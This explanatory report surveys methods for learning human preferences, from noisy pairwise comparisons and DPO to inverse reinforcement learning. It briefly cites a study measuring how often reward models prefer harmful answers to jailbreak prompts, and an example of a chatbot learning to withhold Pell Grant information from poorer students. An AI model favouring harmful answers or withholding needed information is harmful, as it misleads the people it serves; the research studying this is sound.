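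One recommendation is to try both ratings and comparisons on a few items with known answers. However, nobody has a set of correct answers for what people value. A developer can check whether raters are consistent, but consistent ratings can still be wrong.

The error also depends on which pairs are compared. If the items form two groups and only one compared pair includes an item from each, the guaranteed error grows with the cube of the number of items. When the comparisons are well spread, it grows with the square. A developer who wants to rank drinks and cakes together should therefore ask for many comparisons of drinks with cakes.

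### What mistakes reveal

The woman who chose tea 8 times in 10 has revealed only that β times her utility gap is 1.39. She may have a strong preference and choose carelessly (β = 1, gap 1.39), or a weak preference and choose carefully (β = 10, gap 0.139).

If she also chooses coffee over water 73% of the time, β times the gap between those two drinks' scores is 1. Provided β is the same for both pairs, she prefers tea to coffee 1.39 times as strongly as she prefers coffee to water. Her choices reveal this ratio only because she sometimes chooses the drink she likes less. If she never did, they would reveal only the order of the three drinks, and the fitting procedure would break down because the loss would keep falling as the gaps grew. Developers can prevent this by adding a penalty for large scores, but then the penalty, rather than her choices, determines the size of the gaps.

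The strength of a preference matters when a machine has to take risks. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies machines that learn from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. Developers usually assume that people favour the clip with the higher *partial return*, the total reward collected during the clip. The paper describes three situations in which even unlimited comparisons made this way can't identify the best way to act.

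1. *People never make mistakes.* A machine can play safe and get 0, or take a risk with an even chance of winning or of losing 10. If a win is worth 11, it should take the risk, and if a win is worth 9, it should play safe. People who judge the outcomes prefer the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss in both cases.
2. *The task can end early.* Suppose each step towards a goal costs 1, so the machine should hurry. Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes each step *earn* 1, so the machine should avoid the goal for ever. But it raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so no comparison changes.
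3. *Each clip is one step long.* The comparisons then show nothing about how much people discount later rewards. Chatbot developers use comparisons of this kind, with a whole answer as the step, though discounting matters only if something follows the answer.

Mistakes solve the first problem in principle. With β = 0.1, people would choose the win over the safe result 75% of the time if the win is worth 11 and 71% if it is worth 9. They would choose the safe result over the loss 73% of the time in both cases, so the machine could infer whether a win outweighs a loss by comparing the two rates. With β = 1, people would wrongly reject the win only once in 60,000 comparisons if it is worth 11 and once in 8,000 if it is worth 9, so the machine would need an enormous dataset to tell these apart.

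Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. For example, partial return favours a car speeding towards a wall over one that escapes a crash with a scrape, because the speeding car hasn't lost anything yet. Regret favours the car that escapes. In the gamble, people who judge by regret prefer both risky clips to the safe one if a win is worth 11, and prefer the safe clip to both risky ones if it is worth 9.

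The paper proves that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best way to act, even if people make no mistakes. The proof is useful only if people judge decisions rather than results. In a simple delivery game, regret predicted people's comparisons better than partial return. Regret will probably work less well where raters can't tell what the best action was.

### Labels flipped at random

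Under the logit rule, people make more mistakes when options are close in value, which is why the mistakes are informative. Other mistakes have nothing to do with the options, such as pressing the wrong button. If raters do this in a proportion ε of comparisons, then

observed preference = (1 − ε) × true preference + ε × (1 − true preference)

If each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.2, a true preference of 90% appears as 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The inferred gap between the two options falls from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. Their inferred order stays correct, because a true preference above 50% still appears above 50% whenever ε is below a half.

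The inferred gaps are not in the same proportion to each other as the true gaps. A true preference of 99%, with a gap of 4.60, appears as 79.4%, with a gap of 1.35. Suppose people choose tea over coffee 99% of the time and coffee over water 90% of the time, and a machine can either serve coffee or take a gamble with a 40% chance of tea and a 60% chance of water. On the true gaps, the gamble beats coffee by 0.4 × 4.60 − 0.6 × 2.20 = 0.52. On the inferred gaps, it falls short by 0.09, so the machine wrongly serves coffee even though it ranks the three drinks correctly.

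If ε is known, solving the equation for the true preference corrects the error:

true preference = (observed preference − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

This turns 74% back into 90%. The correction also magnifies chance variation, so estimating the 90% with the same precision takes about six times as many comparisons as it would without flips. A wrong value of ε also distorts the estimate: assuming 25% instead of 20% would give 98%, and a gap of 3.89. The observed 74% isn't enough to determine ε, because it could equally come from a true preference of 74% with no flips. Researchers can estimate ε by including some pairs with an obvious answer and counting how often raters get them wrong, but people may make different mistakes on harder pairs.

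Developers can build the correction into training. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) fits a language model to comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for noisy labels. If L(A, B) is the usual loss when the label says A is better than B, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) × L(A, B) − ε × L(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose A is the better answer and ε is 0.2. The label is right 80% of the time and contributes (0.8 × L(A, B) − 0.2 × L(B, A)) / 0.6. The other 20% of the time it is wrong and contributes the same expression with A and B swapped. On average the L(B, A) terms cancel, leaving exactly L(A, B), the same loss as if no labels had been flipped. At ε = 0.5 the labels carry no information about which answer is better, and the formula divides by zero.

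*Label smoothing* is a common alternative that adds the second term instead of subtracting it and doesn't divide. It keeps a model from becoming too sure of a label, but it doesn't undo the flips. With ε = 0.2, it turns the observed 74% into a target of 64%, and the gap shrinks again, to 0.59. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compares its own method with both of these in tests with up to 40% of the labels flipped.

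Randomly flipping preference labels makes language models trained on them worse. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a model trained by ordinary DPO with 10% of its labels flipped won 45.9% of head-to-head comparisons against a model trained on the original labels. With 30% flipped, it won 34.5%. The paper's method gives less weight to labels that look wrong, and its models beat the one trained on the original labels at every flip rate. The original labels probably contained errors too, and the method could also give those less weight. At most half of the labels it flagged had actually been flipped, so reversing them all would have introduced at least as many errors as it removed.

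The *order* of answers is more robust. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded judgments and tests how often they pick the better of two answers. Replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered the average score on one benchmark from 0.843 to only 0.757, and guessing would score about 0.5.

Another option is to pool all the clips that raters preferred instead of fitting each pair separately. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) do this in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, rewarding a simulated robot for behaving like the pool as a whole, so a few wrong labels make little difference. Their robots performed about equally well when between 0% and 20% of the labels were wrong, while some other methods lost up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets. All the methods got worse at 40%.

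### Noise that depends on the content

When raters make more mistakes on some options than on others, the inferred order of the options can change, as well as the gaps between them. Suppose people compare two answers, A and B, with a third answer, C, but never with each other. If they read carefully, they would prefer A to C 90% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. But A is long and technical, and raters mix up the two answers in 40% of the comparisons that involve it. A then appears to beat C only 58% of the time, while B still wins 80%. In log-odds, the inferred gap over C is 0.32 for A and 1.39 for B, so the reward model ranks B above A. This happens even though raters mix up the answers less than half the time for every pair, and a single correction for the whole dataset wouldn't restore the order.

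*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) simulated raters with several patterns of error. The raters compared clips of three simulated robots, and the robots learned from these comparisons using RIME, a method that filters out suspicious labels. The table gives the robots' average final scores (higher is better) when 30% of the labels were wrong.

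| Which labels were wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs the reward model scored about equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| A mixture of the last two criteria | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Errors that depended on content hurt performance more than random errors for two of the robots, but not for the Walker. The averages come from five runs that often differed by more than 100 points, so the smaller differences between averages mean little.

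RIME searches for labels that strongly contradict the reward model's predictions. Random errors often fall on pairs with an obvious winner, where they are easy to detect. Errors on near-ties are harder to detect because the model has no strong prediction for them to contradict.

Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that don't filter labels. RIME was the best of the four in 6% of the HalfCheetah tests, 37% of the Walker tests and 44% of the Quadruped tests. They take this as a sign that filtering often fails. But if all four methods were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time, and RIME did better than that on Walker and Quadruped.

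Errors on similar options needn't do much harm. In one test, the raters were three vision-language models, AI systems that can judge images. The smallest got 46% of its comparisons wrong in a pole-balancing task. The machine that learned from those comparisons still scored −201, much better than the −2,237 scored by one that learned from labels with the same proportion of random errors. Most of the model's mistakes were between nearly identical images, where choosing the worse one matters little. In a harder task with a robot arm and a football, the same three models got 30–46% of comparisons wrong, and no machine learned the task from either kind of label.

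The near-tie errors in the table did more damage partly because they were systematic rather than random. The simulated raters gave the wrong answer on every pair whose gap was below a certain size, so the reward model learned to rank close options in reverse order.

### Disagreement that isn't noise

So far, this report has treated labels that go against the majority as mistakes, but people can also give opposite answers because they want different things. Suppose a chatbot can add jokes to its answers, and 60% of users gain 1 unit of value from the jokes while 40% lose 3. If everyone reports their preference accurately, jokes win 60% of the comparisons, and a reward model trained on those comparisons scores answers with jokes 0.41 higher than plain ones. Yet the average change in value per user is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the jokes make users worse off on average. Treating the minority's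 labels as accidental flips and correcting for them would raise the jokes' score even further.

More comparisons wouldn't help, because they would look exactly the same if the 40% lost only 1, which would make the jokes worth 0.2 on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this result. They define *hidden context* as anything that affects people's feedback but isn't included in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what day it is or which instructions the rater was following. With hidden context, no method that uses only comparisons can always rank options by their average utility, even with unlimited data. Ratings can make this possible because someone who loses 3 can give a lower score than someone who loses 1, but only if the raters' scales are comparable and nobody exaggerates.

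In one of the paper's examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college applications. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to leave out the grant, which saves most students a little time but deprives the poorer ones of information they badly need.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if raters compare every pair of options equally often, a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. An irrelevant third option can then change the order of the first two. Suppose the chatbot could also answer in a formal style. The 60% rank jokes first, then plain answers, then formal ones. The 40% rank plain answers first, then formal ones,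 then jokes.

| Style | Beats jokes | Beats plain | Beats formal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Plain | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Formal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model now ranks plain answers above jokes, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% pretended to like formal answers better than plain ones, the average for plain answers would fall to 40%, and jokes would win again.

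Hidden context is sometimes harmless. If it adds the same kind of random variation to each option independently, a Bradley-Terry model generally still ranks the options by average utility. Day-to-day changes in mood may roughly meet this condition. The joke example doesn't, because the jokes divide people much more than plain answers do.

Comparisons also give extreme preferences less weight than averaging utilities would. This can be an advantage, because averaging lets a few people who have very strong preferences, or claim to, outweigh everyone else.

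### Keeping track of disagreement

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a *range* of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In the version that Siththaranjan and colleagues call the mean-and-variance model, each answer has an average score μ and a spread σ, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

A large spread suggests that people disagree about the answer. But the spread also depends partly on the model's assumption that scores follow a bell curve. Comparisons can't reveal the full distribution of scores without some assumption of that kind.

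They tested the idea on comparisons Anthropic had collected to train chatbots. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They hid which criterion the raters had used from the reward models, then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to a harmless prompt |
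|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, both, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows come from a version that assigns probabilities to several possible scores for each answer. Judging answers by the low end of their range more than halved jailbreak failures without reducing helpfulness. A helpful but harmful answer scores high under one set of instructions and low under the other, so the low end of its range is poor. This is a form of the caution that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe, and it has the same drawback. In the college example, it could lead a chatbot to avoid mentioning the Pell Grant because most students don't want to hear about it.

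A more direct remedy is to record the context. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) use raters' written reasons, an expert list of values or the raters' backgrounds to sort judgments into groups that reflect different values. Each group gets its own scores and its own noise level u in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the probability of preferring A to B depends on (r_A − r_B)/u. A group whose members answer inconsistently can then have a high u without affecting the other groups' scores. The method needs information that many datasets lack. It also leaves open how to combine the groups when a chatbot has to give everyone the same answer, and the groups' scores aren't automatically on a common scale.

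### How often raters agree

Rajaram and colleagues cite studies in which human raters disagreed about 25% of the time, and they give 5% to 38% as a realistic range for error rates. An error rate can't be calculated from a disagreement rate alone. If every question had a right answer and two raters each made mistakes independently at rate ε, they would disagree in 2ε(1 − ε) of cases, so 25% disagreement would mean an error rate of about 15%. If they disagreed only because they wanted different things, neither would be making mistakes. If they both made the same mistake, it wouldn't show up as disagreement.

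Experts can disagree much more than this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences between two proposals matched those of their colleagues 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

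Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But among judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after. It rose to 83% when the confident researcher had also scored the proposals at least two points apart, though this comes from fewer than 20 pairs.

Baig and colleagues also analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed:

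| Cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, novelty and so on | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Only some of these disagreements are noise. Misreading is an error that a second look can fix. People with different expectations disagree about facts, which evidence could settle in time. The 21% who weighed importance and novelty differently may have had different values, and correcting for random flips would treat those values as mistakes.

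The team used the most reliable judgments to build a test of whether AI models can predict experts' preferences. It contains 92 pairs of proposals, and other researchers agree with its labels an estimated 77% of the time. The team usually had to estimate this by comparing one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second, so differences in how generously they score count as disagreement. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

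Choosing pairs this way produces cleaner labels partly because it leaves out contested questions. A reward model trained only on these pairs would learn what experts agree on but have little evidence about cases where their preferences differ.

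## Inferring values from demonstrations

People reveal what they like through their actions as well as their words. A driver who takes the coast road home every evening, though the motorway is quicker, gives some evidence that she values the view. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover a person's utility function from behaviour like this. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the best way to act given a known *reward*, which is the utility of each step, whereas the inverse problem is to infer the reward from the actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it to machine learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal.

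### A walk past a café

Suppose a woman walks past one café to reach another. The near café is worth 1 to her, and the far one costs her 1 more to reach. An observer knows this much, but he doesn't know whether the far café is worth 3 to her, because she loves it, or only 1. He thinks the two are equally likely. The logit rule tells him how likely she would be to choose the far café in each case:

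| | Loves the far café | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Far café, less the extra walk | 2 | 0 |
| Near café | 1 | 1 |
| Chance she picks the far one, β = 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Chance she picks the far one, β = 3 | 95% | 5% |

He then applies Bayes' rule. At β = 1, the probability that she loves the far café rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

At β = 3, the probability that she loves the far café rises to 0.95, because a careful chooser is less likely to have walked there by mistake. Repeated walks by a less careful chooser can provide equally strong evidence. At β = 1, each walk multiplies the odds that she loves it by 2.72, so three walks also bring the probability to 0.95, provided her errors are independent.

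The calculation assumes she knew about both cafés. If she was set on having coffee and didn't know the near café existed, she would have gone to the far one whatever she thought of it, so the probability stays at 0.5.

### Choices that pay off later

Most actions are worth taking only for what they lead to. Turning left at the post office isn't pleasant in itself, but it may be the way to a good coffee. To score such a choice, the observer needs the total utility she can expect if she takes action a in situation s and then acts as well as possible. Researchers call this quantity Q(s, a | θ). The posterior after a series of observed actions is

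P(θ | actions) ∝ P(θ) × Π_t [exp(β × Q(s_t, a_t | θ)) / Σ_a exp(β × Q(s_t, a | θ))]

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and Π_t means that the terms for all the observed actions are multiplied together.

The difficulty is the number of utility functions to consider. If a town has 20 street corners and each could have any of ten rewards, there are 10²⁰ possibilities. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by sampling. Their algorithm works as follows:

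1. Pick a utility function at random and work out the best way to act under it.
2. Change the function slightly and compute how good each action would be under the new version. If the old plan is no longer the best one, revise it.
3. Compare how probable the two versions are, given the prior and the observed actions. If the new one is more probable, move to it. If it is only a third as probable, move to it with probability one third, and otherwise stay put.
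4. Repeat many times, keeping a record of every function visited.

In the long run the algorithm visits each function in proportion to its posterior probability. In the café example, it would spend 73% of its steps on the function in which she loves the far café. Step 3 needs only the ratio of two probabilities, so the computer never has to add up all 10²⁰ probabilities.

A machine that has to act on the result can use the average of the sampled utility functions. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best plan for this average reward has the smallest expected loss across the posterior. Theloss-minimizing calculation is the same as in adaptive utility, except that an observer does it. Before the walk, the far café was worth 2 on average, or 1 after subtracting 1 for the trip, so a machine fetching her coffee would have been indifferent. After the walk, at β = 1, the far café is worth 0.73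 × 3 + 0.27 × 1 = 2.46 on average, or 1.46 after subtracting the trip, so the machine should go there.

The 2007 paper leaves out part of the logit rule. It scores an observed action by exp(β × Q) and treats the denominator as a constant, although it depends on θ. In the café example, ignoring the near café in this way would give odds of e² to 1, or a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.73. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, call this score an "ad hoc choice" and probably the method's weakest point. They keep the whole rule and treat β as another unknown.

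The observer can learn about β because it affects how consistent her choices are. Suppose he thinks β is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and he sees her go to the far café on three days out of four. If β were 3, her choices would probably have been more consistent, so the probability that β is 1 rises to 74%. The probability that she loves the far café is then 91%.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also show that a machine can serve a person's preferences better than she does. If the woman loves the far café and β is 1, she still goes to the near one 27% of the time, and her coffees are worth 1.73 on average. A machine that had learned her taste would choose the far café every time, and each coffee would be worth 2.

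Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person acts in the same way throughout. They also assume that she is trying to get as much reward as she can and isn't exploring, which excludes the learners whom Abdel Sadek and colleagues study.

### Taxi drivers and Danish cars

Even perfect behaviour fits many utility functions. If the woman cared about nothing, every route would be equally good, so anything she did would be optimal. The logit rule makes this explanation less likely, because under that rule someone who didn't care would go to each café half the time, and she doesn't.

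Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the logit rule to whole routes instead of single turns:

P(route | θ) ∝ exp(total reward of the route)

As in the Bradley-Terry formula, the rewards include the factor β. Applying the logit rule at each choice can give different probabilities from applying it to whole routes. Suppose a driver has three equally good routes. At the first junction, one road leads straight to her destination and the other soon forks into two. If she applies the rule at each junction, she takes the direct road half the time and each branch of the fork a quarter of the time. If she applies it to whole routes, she takes each a third of the time, so the layout of the roads doesn't make her seem to prefer one route.

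Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS devices recorded more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and learned how much the drivers as a group disliked each one. The table shows how well several methods predicted 7,403 trips that the team had held back.

| Method | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
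|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Earlier method without probabilities | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Logit rule at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Logit rule over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Learning the drivers' preferences helped, but simply assuming that they want to arrive quickly achieved most of the same performance. The two forms of the logit rule differed by only 1.5 percentage points in distance.

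Researchers have since applied the method at a much larger scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a 2024 study that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a model with 360 million parameters. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Such large systems usually produce a single best estimate of the reward. Bayesian methods keep the uncertainty but have been harder to scale. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this difficulty by learning a distribution over the Q values directly. It presents the first Bayesian method shown to learn from raw pixels, tested on two Atari games among other tasks.

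Rawat and Rust point out that economists independently arrived at much the same formula, but attributed the randomness to influences the analyst can't see rather than to errors.

Economists also give a good reason to infer preferences instead of copying behaviour. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the rate has changed so little that past behaviour can't show what Danes would do under a lower one. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 study that inferred what Danish car owners want and then simulated other taxes. It found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could leave most people better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. A model that only copied what Danes do now could not have predicted these effects. Similarly, a machine that has inferred why the woman walks to the far café can work out what to do when that café is closed.

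### False beliefs and broken plans

The walker who had never noticed the near café was acting on a false belief, not choosing carelessly, and adjusting β is a poor way to describe that. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, propose that the observer model such beliefs and infer them together with the person's preferences.

Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that she doesn't know about the near café, and β is 1. If she loves the far café, the chance that she goes there is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.87. If she doesn't, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.63. Seeing her go there raises the probability that she loves it to only 0.58, and the probability that she is unaware of the near café from a half to two thirds. He learns a little about both her taste and her knowledge, because either could explain her choice.

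Evans and colleagues also model people who make plans and then abandon them. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward that is d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a higher k means a more impatient person. If each step is a day and k = 1, a person would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to her today. She would also choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30, because these are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to her today, but on day 30 she would switch to the $100.

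The same thing can happen on a walk. Suppose Alice values a meal at a vegetarian café at 6 and a doughnut at 4, again with k = 1. When she sets out, the doughnut shop is four steps away and the café is five, so the doughnut feels worth 4/5 = 0.8 and the meal 6/6 = 1, and she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut feels worth 4 and the meal, still one step away, feels worth 6/2 = 3, so she goes in and buys the doughnut.

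Evans and colleagues call someone like Alice *naive* because she doesn't foresee her own change of mind. Beth has the same tastes but is *sophisticated*. She knows she would change her mind at the door, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

An observer who assumes that Alice plans consistently will conclude that she prefers doughnuts and took an odd route to get one, or that she is careless. If he allows for temptation and knows that the doughnut is worth 4 to her, he can infer that she values the café at more than 4.8, because she set out for it, and at less than 8, because she didn't walk past the doughnut shop.

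The trio's program considers many possible people, each with their own tastes, beliefs, impatience, noise and degree of foresight, and updates its beliefs about all of these at once. They compared its conclusions with those of human judges in three experiments:

1. They showed 120 people a walk like Alice's or Beth's, after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the vegetarian café. The judges rated several explanations. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth.
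2. Another 71 people saw one of these walks without any background and wrote their own explanations. The program and the judges agreed on the three most plausible types of explanation for each walk. False beliefs and simple preferences did better than temptation, because temptation explains the walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.
3. A last group of 50 people saw someone eat doughnuts on two trips and take the long way round to the vegetarian café on a third. The program gave a probability of 59% that this person really preferred the café, and 54% of the judges thought so too. A model without temptation concludes that the person prefers doughnuts.

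The third result, 54% with 50 judges, is hard to distinguish from an even split, so it mainly shows that people don't simply count visits. The experiments also use human opinion as the standard, but judges who share an intuition about temptation could all be wrong about a particular walker.

### Short-sighted planners

People may also fail to look far enough ahead. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people steering a simulated pedestrian across busy roads and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. Standard methods assume that people weigh all the future consequences of each move. The team instead trained several planners that share one reward function but count rewards over different numbers of steps, from two to ten in the pedestrian task. A second model then estimates how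 far ahead people are looking in each situation.

At each moment a player had five possible actions. On new episodes, the standard method's best guess of the player's action was right 54.9% of the time for pedestrians and 62.9% for drivers. Allowing for limited foresight raised these figures to 64.7% and 71.8%.

The two methods nevertheless learned consistent rewards, so the better predictions came from a better account of how people plan. That is reassuring for anyone who has used the standard method on tasks like these, but the result doesn't hold everywhere. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates a driver with limited attention who overlooks some things on the road. It then searches for rewards, noise levels and discount rates that would make a driver who notices everything behave in the same way. In one simple scenario, no combination captured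 the driver's behaviour.

Better prediction doesn't guarantee better values in any case, since different mixtures of values and mistakes can produce the same actions.

### What risky choices reveal

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves that uncertainty about the facts can make a person's values easier to infer, although one might expect the opposite.

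Suppose a health official decides which travellers to quarantine during an outbreak. If a perfect test shows that a traveller is healthy, any official would let him go, and if it shows that he is infected, any official would hold him. A thousand such decisions would reveal nothing about how she weighs freedom against safety. Now suppose there are no tests, only symptoms. Let q be the chance that a traveller is infected, c the cost of holding a healthy one, and 1 − c the cost of releasing an infected one. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can add up to 1. On average, holding him costs (1 − q) × c and releasing him costs q × (1 − c). Holding him is better when

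q ≥ c

If an official holds travellers with a 12% chance of infection and releases those with an 8% chance, her threshold c for holding a traveller must be between 0.08 and 0.12. If c is 0.1, she thinks releasing an infected traveller is nine times as bad as holding a healthy one.

Laidlaw and Russell also calculate how many decisions the observer needs. To find c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see

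ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how often the chance of infection falls close to the official's threshold. If the travellers' chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, the observer needs about 740. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. When every case is clear-cut, p is zero, and no number of decisions is enough.

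The result assumes that the observer knows each traveller's chance of infection and that the official minimises her expected losses. Laidlaw and Russell relax the second assumption for people who ignore some of the evidence, such as a rushed doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows what the doctor looks at, he needs about as many decisions as before. If he doesn't, he can still find c under a further technical condition, but the number of decisions he needs grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The theory doesn't cover people who misjudge probabilities in the ways psychologists have described.

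Chance plays the same role here as the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that fixed the utility of Bangkok, except that nobody has to set up the lottery. It can also reveal how strongly the woman prefers the far café, even if she never makes mistakes. If the far café is always open, her walk there shows only that it is worth more than 2 to her. But suppose it is sometimes closed, in which case she has no coffee and a wasted walk. If she sets out when it has an 80% chance of being open but not when the chance is 60%, it must be worth between 2.5 and 3.33 to her.

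An observer often knows what a person is trying to collect, such as money, but not how she feels about risk. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a choice between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. Someone who has already won €1,000 may well gamble, while someone who has won nothing may take the €50. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods can't represent this difference because they assume that past earnings don't affect how people act in a given situation. Lazzati and Metelli add a utility function over the total earned, and prove that its shape has no effect on behaviour when outcomes don't depend on chance. Even when they do, behaviour in one setting usually fits a range of utility functions, some of which would give wrong predictions in other settings. Observing the person in several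 settings narrows the range.

### Learning from corrections

A person supervising a robot can let it work and step in when it goes wrong, instead of demonstrating the whole task. Her correction shows that she prefers the new path to the one the robot had planned. But the correction may be imperfect, because she might push the robot's arm only far enough to make its path acceptable. The timing of her correction is also evidence of her preferences.

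Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people who had watched a robot arm pick up and place objects. They turned each correction into a set of comparisons and fitted a value function to these comparisons with a probit rule. Some compared the corrected path with the planned one. Others compared successive moments before the person stepped in, on the assumption that she thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse.

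They tested the results by inferring where the person wanted the robot to go and by predicting how many seconds remained until she would step in. On the first test, a score of 0 is perfect.

| Comparisons used | Error in the goal | Error in the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corrected path over whole planned path | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected over planned, moment by moment | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Each moment before the correction over the next | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
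| The same, but improving at first and then getting worse | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The way people corrected the robot best predicted what they wanted, while the timing of their corrections best predicted when they would correct it again. Comparing the paths moment by moment worked much better for inferring the goal than judging the whole path at once, probably because it shows which part of the plan was wrong. A model with separate value functions for how and when people made corrections did about as well on each test as the best single method, and it also worked for people whose corrections were not in its training data.

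Nobody can observe the supervisors' true values, so both tests are indirect. The training also used the correct goals, which a robot in a home kitchen wouldn't have. No robot has yet acted on these value functions, so it is unknown whether they would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

Bayes' rule makes it easy to combine demonstrations with other feedback, as long as each kind has its own likelihood. Suppose the woman walks to the far café, and on another day she says that its coffee is better than the near café's. At β = 1, she would say this 88% of the time if the coffees are worth 3 and 1 to her, and 50% of the time if both are worth 1. The walk multiplies the odds that she loves the far café by 2.72 and the remark by 1.76, so the probability rises to 0.83. The remark adds less than the walk because someone who valued the coffees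 equally would still have to name one as better.

Demonstrations from several people combine in the same way if those people have the same tastes. In the café example, one walk by someone with β = 3 counts as much as three walks by people with β = 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) reviews methods that estimate each person's reliability and give more weight to the more reliable people. The paper itself belongs to a different tradition, in which researchers look for every reward function consistent with the demonstrations instead of picking the most likely one.

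Comparisons can also help explain why people act as they do. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) use comparisons and demonstrations to learn what a value such as safety means in a particular setting and how much weight each person gives to each value. They tested the method in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers choosing routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

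In the road simulation, the values are correlated, which makes the weights harder to learn. If the safest route is usually also the quickest, a driver who takes it on those trips may care about safety, speed or both. Her choices can show which matters more to her only on trips where the safest route is slower.

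## Learning from people who are still discovering their preferences

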